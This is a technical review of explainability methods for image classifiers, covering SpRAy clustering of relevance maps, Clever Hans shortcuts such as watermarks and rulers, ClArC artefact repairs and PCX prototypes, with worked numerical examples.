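A source tag covers very few pixels, so adding one hardly changes how similar two photographs are. But if a classifier relies on the tag, it can account for most of the total relevance in the classifier's relevance map. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves instead of their relevance maps, photographs with similar colours and scenes ended up close together, the eigenvalues suggested a single group, and the tagged photographs did not stand out.

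Photographs can also form groups that reflect the collection and have nothing to do with the classifier, as when the aeroplane photographs divided into aeroplanes in the sky and aeroplanes on the ground. Some of the photographs with blue sky also formed a group in the network's relevance maps, but only the maps showed that the relevance was on the border.

The researchers found the same contrast with networks that play video games. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers recorded 931 moments of a game and clustered both the screen images and the relevance maps for the network's moves. The images formed many small clusters, mostly of moments close together in time, because the wall changes slowly as bricks disappear. The maps formed two or three clusters. The largest covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and a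 smaller one covered the end, when the network had dug a tunnel through the side and the ball was bouncing above the wall.

Clustering the relevance maps therefore gives information about the model that clustering the raw data cannot. The horse results show this most directly, because both classifiers received the same photographs but only one classifier's relevance maps formed separate groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also computed a simpler summary, the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box around the object divided by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, so it relied more on the surroundings. But a ratio averaged over the class combines the tags with the hurdles, so it cannot show that the classifier used different surroundings for different photographs.

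### Naming the groups

SpRAy groups images automatically, but a person has to look at the groups and decide, for example, that one has its relevance on hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the method summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", which is true only of the grouping. Their other description of it, "semi-automated", is more accurate.

Two aids make this easier. The first, t-SNE, plots the maps as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar ones close together. It is optional and is not used to find the groups. The second is to average the heatmaps in each group, as *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does with brain scans. Averaging within a group is more useful than averaging over a whole class, because the clustering has already separated the strategies.

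The person can still choose the wrong name, because a heatmap does not show whether a hurdle's colour or shape mattered. A name is a hypothesis about the feature and needs to be tested by changing the image, as the researchers did with the tag and the padding.

### The same feature in different places

The horse classifier used the tag in both upright and wide photographs, but SpRAy put them into two groups, probably because it compares the maps cell by cell. A tag 120 pixels wide covers 5 of the 20 columns in a photograph 480 pixels wide, and almost 7 in one that is 360 pixels wide, so its relevance ends up in different cells.

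A smaller grid makes the problem clearer. Suppose each map has four cells, and three photographs have all their relevance in one cell:

| Photograph | Evidence | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tag in the bottom left corner | (0, 0, 9, 0) |
| 2 | tag in the bottom right corner | (0, 0, 0, 9) |
| 3 | hoof in the bottom left corner | (0, 0, 9, 0) |

The maps of photographs 1 and 3 are identical, although the evidence is quite different. The maps of photographs 1 and 2 are as far apart as two such maps can be, although both show a tag. Clustering can therefore split one strategy across several groups or put several strategies in one group, so the number of groups may not match the number of strategies.

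Features without a fixed place are harder still. Delzer and Bender mention background texture and colour casts, which can cover the same pixels. They recommend clustering relevance from a deeper layer, where different filters are more likely to respond to different features. If we sum each filter's relevance over all positions, the same filters have high relevance whichever corner a tag is in. But we can then no longer see the evidence directly on the image and have to work out what each filter responds to, as with the numbered concepts in CoReX.

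### Unclear gaps and rare strategies

For most of the PASCAL classes, the eigenvalues rose steadily after the first, which suggested a single group. Jumps in the eigenvalues did not always determine the number of groups. The horse maps had one jump after the third eigenvalue and another after the fourth, so the count of four strategies is partly a judgement. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls the number of clusters a critical decision.

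A bias does not always produce a clear jump in the eigenvalues. The Fisher vector classifier treated empty background in the upper part of the image, especially the top left, as evidence for an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this bias in the t-SNE plot, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues.

A shortcut that covers a whole class is the most serious case. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place, and the classifier always relied on it, all the maps would be alike. The eigenvalues would indicate one group, as they do for a classifier that uses only the horses. SpRAy finds differences between strategies, so a person should also look at a few maps from any class that forms a single group.

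At the other extreme, a strategy may affect too few images to form a separate group. With 300 images, each map is linked to its six nearest neighbours. If only five images share a strategy, each map has only four others in its group to link to, so at least two of its links must go outside the group. The five maps therefore can't form a completely separate part of the graph, however unusual they are. They might still produce a small eigenvalue, but they could just as well be absorbed into a larger group.

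Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets in which an irrelevant feature almost always accompanied one class. They clustered the relevance maps to try to identify the very few images that broke the pattern. They report that SpRAy performed poorly when the imbalance was severe or the features were complex. It worked well in a simple demonstration with handwritten digits, where half the zeros were red and the rest of the digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. But the two kinds of zero were equally common, which is about the easiest case for a clustering method.

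### Do the maps reflect the later layers?

SpRAy is only as reliable as the relevance maps it clusters. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) argues that several popular LRP rules lose the information in a network's later layers, including the last one, which decides between the classes. If this is right, a heatmap for "cat" may be almost the same as one for "dog".

The argument is easiest to follow for the rule that counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, and the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. We begin once with all the relevance on the first neuron, as if explaining "cat", and once with all of it on the second, as if explaining "dog":

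| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to two fifths of its size. After ten layers it is about 0.0001, and the two explanations are practically identical. In a real network the shares differ from layer to layer, but Sixt and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the relevance still arrives at the bottom in the same proportions, whatever it was at the top. The later layers can then change only the overall strength of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

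Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes on 150% to one neuron and −50% to the other, the total is still conserved, but the difference doubles at every layer instead of shrinking. This may keep the two explanations distinct, though it can also make the maps noisy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule between these extremes for their network. It doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones once. For contributions of 8 and −2 to an output of 6, it assigns relevances of 12 and −6. The proof does not cover this rule, so Sixt and colleagues tested it. They passed different random relevance values down from the last layer of a network and compared the results. In VGG16 and ResNet-50, the results pointed in almost the same direction for this rule too, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Of the methods they tested, only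 the basic LRP rule and a related method called DeepLIFT did not converge.

They also compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using 200 ImageNet photographs. The two were almost identical for the converging rules. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced nearly indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". A mixed version, with the basic rule in the last layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers, helped only partly. In VGG16, the last layers could then strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, but could not bring out different details within those areas.

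### A reply from the developers of LRP

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, object to one of the tests behind this criticism. The test replaces the weights in the later layers with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. Sixt and colleagues had found that many LRP maps stayed much the same, and other researchers had used the test to compare explanation methods.

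Binder and colleagues show that noise can improve a method's score on the test. The test measures how similar the maps are before and after the change, and two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity, so a method that returned random pixels would score extremely well. Gradient-based heatmaps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

A faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same when randomising a layer changes the network only a little. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should have no relevance whether the later layer's weights are trained or random. In networks such as ResNet, some information also bypasses the randomised layer through skip connections. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

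They prefer to test heatmaps by changing the image. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each with blurred copies and recorded how far the score fell. Several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more than those found by three gradient-based methods. They accept that a heatmap should change when the weights do, but recommend the randomisation test only for checking whether it changes at all, not for ranking methods.

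This is a convincing case against using the test as a ranking. It does not address the proof about positive shares, which involves no randomisation, and it only partly explains why the maps for two different classes should be the same. The cat and the dog both activate the early layers, so both may well have some relevance in either map, but the map for "cat" should still assign more relevance to the cat.

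The two sets of results may be compatible. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, as Sixt and colleagues note, so a heatmap that marks whatever stands out to the network will usually mark the right regions for the blurring test, even if it would mark the same ones for any class. Such a map would show where the network finds information but would be a poor guide to which answer that information supports. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that these maps represent the input information the network uses and should not be read as scores for the inputs.

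The horse result is fairly safe from this dispute. The Fisher vector classifier has no deep stack of layers, the researchers used different rules for it, and editing the tag changed its output. The padding result comes from a network and a disputed rule, but changing the padding changed the network's score for "aeroplane". No such test supports the claim that the network used the jumping horses and not the hurdles, so that claim depends entirely on the heatmaps.

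In other uses of SpRAy, the groups may reflect what the early layers respond to in the images, whichever class the user asks about. A user can check this by computing the maps again for a wrong class. If the horse photographs form the same groups when the maps explain "sofa", the groups are not specific to how the model recognises horses. Another check is to change the explanation method. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that SpRAy works with any method that produces relevance maps, such as covering parts of the image and recording the change in the score. This method takes many runs of the network for each image, but it measures the output directly and does not depend on a rule for dividing relevance between layers.

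## From finding artefacts to removing them: ImageNet, skin lesions and pretrained models

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could examine every class by hand when they used SpRAy to study the horse classifier. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Anders, Marinč and colleagues adapted SpRAy to that scale in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019). In a longer journal version, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2022), they also tried to stop the network from relying on the artefacts they had found.

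Such a repair also tests the explanation. If a cluster of relevance maps shows a real cause of the network's answers, removing that cause has to change the answers.

### Ranking a thousand classes

Anders and colleagues computed LRP maps for a VGG16 network, using the roughly 1,300 training images in each class. Instead of inspecting a thousand sets of eigenvalues, they scored each class by how separable its clusters are. Spectral clustering gives every map a few coordinates. The researchers divided the maps of a class into $K$ clusters and looked for the direction $u$ along which the clusters are furthest apart relative to their own spread:

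$$\tau_K = \max_u \frac{u^\top S_b\, u}{u^\top S_w\, u}$$

The matrix $S_b$ measures how far the cluster means are from the overall mean, and $S_w$ measures how far the maps are from the mean of their own cluster. The final score, $\tau$, is the average over all values of $K$ from 2 to 30, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters.

Suppose one cluster has maps at 0 and 2 along some direction, and another has maps at 10 and 12. The cluster means are 1 and 11, and the overall mean is 6, so the top of the fraction is 25 + 25 = 50. Each map is 1 away from its cluster mean, so the bottom is 4 and the score is 12.5. If the clusters overlapped, with one at 0 and 8 and the other at 4 and 12, the score would be 8/64, or 0.125.

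"Laptop" had the highest score, 4.77, because the class contains many computer-drawn laptops in exactly the same pose. "Stethoscope" came next with 1.28, and "sliding door" was last with 0.41.

To check the ranking, the researchers looked for artefacts by eye in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artefact, so a high score is a good reason to inspect a class. In the other two groups, the score predicted artefacts little better than guessing. Some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts too, so a low score does not rule them out. The researchers judged for themselves which classes had artefacts, and they describe these judgements as subjective.

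SpRAy found most of the artefacts that the researchers planted in a test with handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained a network on data in which 20% of the images of that digit had a distinctive colour. They then coloured all the test images to see which networks had learned to rely on the colour. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30% and the separability score was high, as it should be. SpRAy clearly missed the artefact for 8, where the score was close to zero although the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. The high score for 1 was doubtful because the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

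### Position and depth

To keep SpRAy from separating images that have the same artefact in different places, Anders and colleagues tried another measure of similarity, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. It compares the distances between the relevant points within each map and ignores where those points are in the image. If three relevant points form a triangle with sides of 30, 40 and 50 pixels, the triangle matches any other with the same sides, including shifted, rotated and mirrored copies.

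With this measure, the clusters included the faces of great grey owls and the bright necks of ring-necked snakes, wherever they appeared in the image. But the researchers found these clusters much harder to interpret and returned to ordinary distances for the rest of the analysis. A fixed position often makes a watermark or border easy to recognise in a cluster.

Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance at hidden layers, an approach Delzer and Bender later recommended for features whose position varies. The layer at which clusters were most separable depended on the class. It was the pixel level for "laptop" and "mountain bike", where the artefacts were a laptop lid in a fixed pose and a grey border, respectively. For "swimming trunks", it was the fourth of the layers the researchers numbered.

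At that layer, the two clusters that contributed most to the score showed ordinary swimming trunks. Only the third showed an artefact, men's upper bodies. Automatically discarding the most separable cluster would have removed valid images and kept the artefact, so a person still has to judge which clusters are suspicious.

The researchers also tested whether activations alone, without relevance, would reveal an artefact. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in another collection, CIFAR-10, and trained a network on them. A method that looks for outliers in the activations separated the patched images from the others hardly better than chance. It worked perfectly on a backdoor, where the patch appeared on images of other things that the researchers had deliberately labelled "aeroplane". In those images, only the patch fits the label, whereas images of real aeroplanes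 contain plenty of other evidence for it. This explains why artefacts are hard to find, but the researchers did not run SpRAy on these networks, so the experiment doesn't show that relevance would have done better.

### What the clusters in ImageNet contained

In one cluster of garbage truck images, the relevance fell on a watermark in the bottom left corner. Carton images had a watermark in Chinese characters, and stethoscope images had padding at the top and bottom that was part of the original files. The class "stole", a kind of shawl, had two such clusters, one of photographs with digitally rounded corners and one of photographs in which a wooden mannequin head wore the stole. Many of the "jigsaw puzzle" images were ordinary pictures with one of the same three patterns of puzzle pieces pasted on top.

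Anders and colleagues tested several of these artefacts by adding each one to images of other classes, usually 2,000 of them, and by painting over it in 10 to 44 images of its own class. The table shows the average change in the probability that the network gave to the artefact's class.

| Class | Artefact | Added to other classes | Removed from its own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole | rounded corners | +0.0004 | −0.18 |
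| Stole | mannequin head | +0.008 | −0.37 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | pattern 1 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | pattern 2 | +0.84 | −0.92 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | pattern 3 | +0.95 | −0.93 |
| Mountain bike | grey border | +0.0001 | +0.02 |

The largest effects come from the jigsaw pattern, which is also the most debatable artefact. A picture of a panda with the pattern pasted over it does look like a jigsaw puzzle, and without the pattern it is only a picture of a panda, so the change in the network's prediction was arguably correct. The possible flaw is that the network learned these particular patterns instead of jigsaws in general, and testing this would require photographs of other jigsaws.

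The mannequin head and the rounded corners contributed to the network's answer but did not determine it. Removing them usually left "stole" at the same rank among the network's classes or lowered it by one place. Adding either to other images hardly changed the probability of "stole".

The grey border failed both tests, even though its cluster was well separated and the heatmaps highlighted it. Adding the border to other images moved "mountain bike" down the ranking by about 100 places on average. Anders and colleagues suggest this may be because other classes, such as "espresso maker" and "guillotine", have similar borders. The border might still matter in combination with a bicycle, but removing it from 17 photographs of mountain bikes gave no sign of that. Without these tests, the border would have looked as convincing as the jigsaw patterns.

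### Retraining with the artefact in every class

Class artefact compensation (ClArC) consists of two methods for making a network less sensitive to an artefact. The augmentative form, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to training images of every class and trains the network further, so that the artefact no longer indicates any one class.

For a watermark, they cut out its pixels $z$ and blend them into an image $x$:

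$$h(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, z$$

The opacity $\alpha$ is zero wherever there is no watermark. Where $\alpha$ is 0.5, an image pixel of brightness 40 and a watermark pixel of brightness 240 blend to 140.

They first tried this on five classes, including "garbage truck", with 1,300 training images each. If 100 of the truck images had the watermark and no other images did, any watermarked image would be a truck. Once all 6,500 images have the watermark, only one in five watermarked images is a truck, so the watermark no longer helps identify trucks. The table compares a network trained further on the original images with one trained on the watermarked ones.

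| Further training on | Accuracy on original test images | Accuracy with watermark on every test image |
|---|---|---|
| original images | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| watermarked images | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A successful repair should produce this pattern, but the test set had only 250 images. The gap of 1.6 points is about four images and could easily come from chance in training.

A larger experiment with 100 classes gave mixed results. Retraining clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons. When every test image had a jigsaw pattern added, the unrepaired network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network reached about 50%. Retraining made little difference for the garbage-truck watermark and the rounded corners, mainly because adding them to the test images had hardly reduced the unrepaired network's accuracy.

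### Projecting the artefact out

Retraining is slow, and nobody can paste "men's upper bodies" into an image as easily as a watermark. The projective form, P-ClArC, works on the activations of one layer and leaves the weights alone. The researchers train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it, much as Rabold and colleagues did for noses and mouths. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1, called a concept activation vector. For every new image, they replace the activations $a$ with

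$$a' = a - (v^\top a)\,v + (v^\top z)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact. The formula removes whatever the image has in the direction $v$ and substitutes the amount that a typical clean image has.

For example, suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the image's activations are (9, 7) and the clean average is (2, 6). The activations have a component of 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 11 in the artefact direction $v$, and the clean average has a component of 6. The repair therefore subtracts 5$v$ = (3, 4) from the activations, which leaves (6, 3).

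Removing the artefact also weakens any legitimate feature that points partly in the same direction. If the first activation alone recorded the shape of a mole, subtracting 3 from it would remove some of the evidence about the mole along with the artefact.

Because the weights stay the same, the network cannot learn to use better evidence instead. Anders and colleagues therefore don't expect P-ClArC to improve a network's performance on new data. They consider it useful for estimating how well the network would do without the artefact.

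The coloured digits provide the best check of the method, because the researchers coloured the test images themselves. The projection made the networks more accurate on these images. Accuracy fell greatly when the researchers projected out random directions instead, so the improvement depended on finding the right direction.

### When a repair is good evidence

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor way to judge a repair. Some of ImageNet's validation images have the same artefacts as the training images, so a network that stops using an artefact should lose some correct answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test images have a watermark, and that the network correctly classifies all 50 when it uses the watermark but only 30 when it doesn't. A perfect repair would lower accuracy by two points, but so would a clumsy one that spoiled 20 unrelated answers instead. To tell them apart, we need separate scores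 for images with and without the artefact.

For artefacts that they could not paste into images, Anders and colleagues mixed the vector $v$ into the activations of every image and checked whether the repair restored the original answers. This test is partly circular, because the repair would cancel the change whatever $v$ represented. In the example above, adding 10 times $v$ to the activations gives (15, 15), and the repair turns that into (6, 3), exactly as before.

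The ISIC 2019 photographs are used to train networks to recognise skin cancer. Colourful band-aids appear in them only beside benign moles (melanocytic nevi), so a network that treats a band-aid as evidence of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. The researchers' VGG16 had a test accuracy of 82.15%. The table gives the average probability the network assigned to the true class and to "benign mole" when the researchers mixed in the vector for band-aids at different layers.

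| Layer | True class: with vector | True class: after repair | Benign mole: with vector | Benign mole: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.11 | about 0.96 | 0.94 | about 0.52 |

Without the vector, the two averages were 0.97 and 0.51. At layers 4 and 10, the vector pushed the answers strongly towards "benign mole", so it represents something that the network uses as evidence for that class. At layer 0 it lowered both probabilities, so it did not represent the band-aids properly, but the repair still restored most of the original answers there too. The second and fourth columns are therefore weak evidence of whether the network relied on band-aids. The figures also come from the training images.

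Relevance maps of unaltered photographs are more informative. At layer 10, the repair moved relevance from the band-aids to the moles. But these maps cover only a few examples, and they are the same kind of map that suggested the fault. A more direct test would be to paste band-aids beside melanomas and count how many the network labels as benign before and after the repair.

The method worked less well on the Adience face photographs, where the network used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Anders and colleagues found enough examples with and without collars only among the men, so they learned the vector from men alone. The vector also picked up uncovered ears, and on one woman it treated a pearl necklace as a collar. At layer 10, the repair corrected 8.4% of the network's mistakes on men and 3.1% of those on women. It also turned 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those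 on women into mistakes.

Overall accuracy fell because the network had been right about 94% of the time, so the repair could change far more correct predictions than wrong ones. If that figure held for both groups, the repair would correct about two mistakes and introduce about eight among 1,000 women, and correct about five and introduce about four among 1,000 men. The repair was meant to make the classifier fairer to women with collars, but it seems to have made it slightly worse for women in general.

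### Rulers, pacemakers and medical models

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) combine detection and repair into a repeatable cycle. They tested it on skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, using networks including VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

Their melanoma results show that hidden layers can reveal artefacts that pixel maps miss. When they applied SpRAy to the pixel maps of a ResNet50, the images with a black circle from a microscope formed a cluster, because the circle is always in about the same place. Images with a ruler did not, since a ruler can lie at any position or angle, but they did form a cluster at a layer about three quarters of the way through the network.

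Pahde and colleagues also clustered neurons instead of images, grouping those that tend to be relevant to the same images. This revealed groups for rulers and for a bluish tint. But an artefact that dominates a class may not stand out as unusual. An artificial timestamp in the digestive-tract images and noise added to the electrocardiograms were not always clear outliers, and a method that describes typical strategies was more useful for these.

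The researchers report that they detected every artefact they considered, but only when they chose the right method for each. They had inserted several themselves and knew of others from earlier work. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know which method to trust, and would still need a medical expert to decide whether an unusual cluster is a fault or a rare but valid sign of disease.

Once someone has identified an artefact, its vector can help to find more examples. For each image, the researchers calculate

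$$s = v^\top a$$

and show people the images with the highest scores first. People correct the labels, the researchers fit the vector again, and the cycle continues. This turned up images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The choice of layer matters here as well: vectors from later layers found pacemakers, while those from early layers failed.

Pahde and colleagues call the loss of valid features during a repair "collateral damage". One remedy, reactive P-ClArC, applies the projection only to images that seem to contain the artefact. This would have spared most of the women without collars in the Adience experiment, but probably not the one with the necklace, because the method uses the vector to choose which images to change.

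### Pretrained models

The faults described so far are in classifiers built for particular tasks. Many developers now start from a pretrained model that turns images into vectors, called representations, and train a small classifier on top. Any artefact that shapes the representation can affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learned their representations without class labels. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

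Such a model gives no class score for LRP to divide, so they explained the similarity between two images. If $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$ are the representations, the similarity is their inner product, and a method called BiLRP divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every relevance value for the first image by every value for the second. Suppose two X-rays each have the representation (3, 1), so their similarity is 9 + 1 = 10. If the 3 comes entirely from printed text in each image and the 1 entirely from the lungs, BiLRP assigns 9 to the pair of texts and 1 to the pair of lungs.

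Kauffmann and colleagues found something similar in PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions. They trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19, using X-rays from two collections. The first included only patients without the disease, while the second included patients with and without it. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every test image from the first collection, but in the second it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients to text printed on the images.

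The test set had only 25 negative images from the second collection, so 40% is ten images. The two collections also differ in many ways besides the text, and the researchers did not repair this model. The text is a plausible cause of the false alarms, but this experiment does not establish that it caused them.

Their evidence for CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match images with captions, is much better. BiLRP showed that CLIP judged two garbage trucks similar partly because of a logo in the bottom left corner, the kind of artefact that Anders and colleagues had found in VGG16. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added the logo to every test image. They repeated the test after removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text.

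| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

This test avoids the circularity of the band-aid experiment because the logo was in the images and the repair removed features inside the model. Removing the suspected cause nearly eliminated the logo's effect without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

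SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by recognising altered copies of the same image, relied on the trucks instead of the logo. In photographs of fish, however, they responded to the people holding them. When the researchers kept only photographs showing people and balanced the classes, BarlowTwins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. The supervised network lost only two points, so the difficulty of the photographs explains at most part of the drop.

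Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these faults come more from how the models learn than from the data. Text in an image often helps to match it with a caption, so CLIP's training favours representing text prominently. SimCLR and BarlowTwins train on random crops, and a person in the middle of a photograph is easy to recognise across crops. The differences between the models support this argument, but the models were also trained on different datasets, so the data may still play a large part.

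The researchers recommend repairing the pretrained model once instead of repairing every classifier built on it. This saves a lot of work, but whether a feature is an artefact depends on the task. Text is a distraction when recognising trucks, but it may be the best evidence for identifying a shop from its sign.

### Language models

Researchers have hardly begun to cluster attributions across whole datasets for language models, and no published study seems to have applied SpRAy to one. Kauffmann and colleagues note that LRP now works for transformers, the usual design of language models, and propose such an analysis without carrying it out. One obstacle is that SpRAy groups the relevance maps of a class, whereas a language model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of thousands. Another is that comparing maps position by position makes little sense, because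 the fifth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. Clustering relevance at a hidden layer might avoid the second problem.

Two related studies cluster measurements other than relevance maps. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) examines BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that test rules of grammar. It estimates how much each attention head, a component that passes information between words, contributes to each test, then groups the tests that depend on similar heads. To check the groups, the researchers removed heads and compared the change in accuracy on tests inside and outside a group. In BERT, the difference was statistically significant for three of the five groups they report, including the one for binding, the rules about what words such as "herself" can refer to. The groups show which heads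 the models use for known kinds of grammar, but would not reveal an unexpected artefact in the text.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) come closer to an open-ended search. For each token in its context, they estimate how the model's components would respond if that token were slightly more common in that context in the training data. They then cluster tokens with similar responses. In Pythia-14M, they found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, the structure of computer code and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found.

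Like SpRAy, this method groups inputs by how the model responds to them, not by how similar they look. But these responses do not attribute a particular answer to parts of the input, so a cluster does not show which words in the context led to that answer. Pythia-14M is also tiny compared with the language models people use, and nobody has yet shown that the method can find a Clever Hans strategy in a larger model.

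## Prototypes of decision strategies

SpRAy groups a network's existing predictions into clusters, but it cannot assign a new prediction to one. In the slides for a talk, Lapuschkin (2024) lists this drawback along with "fidgety parameters", trouble with large datasets, and clusters that are not linked to particular concepts inside the network. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) proposed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) as an alternative. PCX clusters predictions by the concepts behind them and represents each cluster by a real photograph.

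### A mixture for each class

PCX treats each filter in a chosen layer as a concept. For every training image of a class, it uses LRP to calculate how much each filter contributed to the class score, summed over all positions in the image. This gives a vector $\nu$ with one number per filter, so 512 numbers for the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

The next step fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the class. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, and a mixture is a weighted sum of several:

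$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

$$\mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2} \det(\Sigma)^{1/2}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\nu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu-\mu)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of concepts, $\mu_i$ is the centre of component $i$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how widely each concept's relevance varies around the centre and which concepts' relevances vary together. The user chooses the number of components.

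Each component represents one decision strategy. Its centre is an average that may not match any actual image, so PCX shows the training image closest to it. PCX also shows the most relevant concepts, a heatmap for each, and example images of what each filter responds to.

### Eight photographs of cartons

Suppose a network has two concepts, "animal" and "watermark", and the class "carton" has eight training photographs. Four show a cat sitting in a carton, and four have a watermark. Their relevances, left unscaled to keep the arithmetic simple, are:

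| Photographs | (animal, watermark) | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| with a cat | (6, 1), (8, 1), (7, 0), (7, 2) | (7, 1) |
| with a watermark | (1, 6), (1, 8), (0, 7), (2, 7) | (1, 7) |

A mixture with two components puts half the weight on each group. Within each group, both concepts have a variance of 0.5 and do not vary together. The formula then reduces to

$$p(\nu) = \frac{0.5}{\pi}\left(e^{-d_1^2} + e^{-d_2^2}\right)$$

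where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from $\nu$ to the two centres. Each training photograph is at a distance of 1 from its own centre, which gives a log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of $p$) of −2.8.

| New prediction | Difference from the "cat" centre | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | (−1, +1) | −3.8 |
| (4, 4) | (−3, +3) | −19.1 |

The first prediction is a little less typical than the training photographs. The second is extremely unusual because, compared with the "cat" prototype, it relies too little on the animal and too much on the watermark.

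A single Gaussian would give the opposite result. Its centre would be (4, 4), the mean of all eight vectors, so the second prediction would count as more ordinary than any of the photographs those vectors came from.

The two groups do not prove that the network contains two separate mechanisms. A network that added the two relevances would give a score of 8 to photographs with (7, 1), (1, 7) and (4, 4). The groups would then exist only because no training photograph had both a cat and a watermark.

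### Concepts instead of pixels

PCX sums relevance over positions, so it avoids SpRAy's problem with source tags in different corners, but the resulting vector does not record how the parts are arranged. A face and a scrambled face could have the same concept relevances, whereas CoReX's rules could describe the difference.

The concepts also help reveal a shortcut that most of a class shares, for which SpRAy may produce only one cluster and so nothing to compare it with. For ImageNet's "carton" class, Dreyer and colleagues found that the prototype's most characteristic concept was the watermark in Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. The watermark is a faint grey overlay, so a user who saw only a typical photograph, as with MMD-critic, would probably notice the box instead.

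### Hens, tigers and blurred ties

The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks on ImageNet, CUB-200 (bird photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). With eight prototypes per class, some ImageNet groups reflected harmless variations, such as the colour of hens or whether polar bears were on ice, in water or against a grey background.

Other groups contained mislabelled images. The class "tiger cat" included tigers, "passenger car" (a railway carriage) included buses, and "lacewing", an insect, included a butterfly called the leopard lacewing. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such errors to the keyword searches that supplied the images. The errors also affect how the network treats correctly labelled animals. For one photograph of a real tiger cat, the closest prototype was a tiger.

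They also found likely shortcuts:

- cats in cartons and buckets
- dogs with tennis balls
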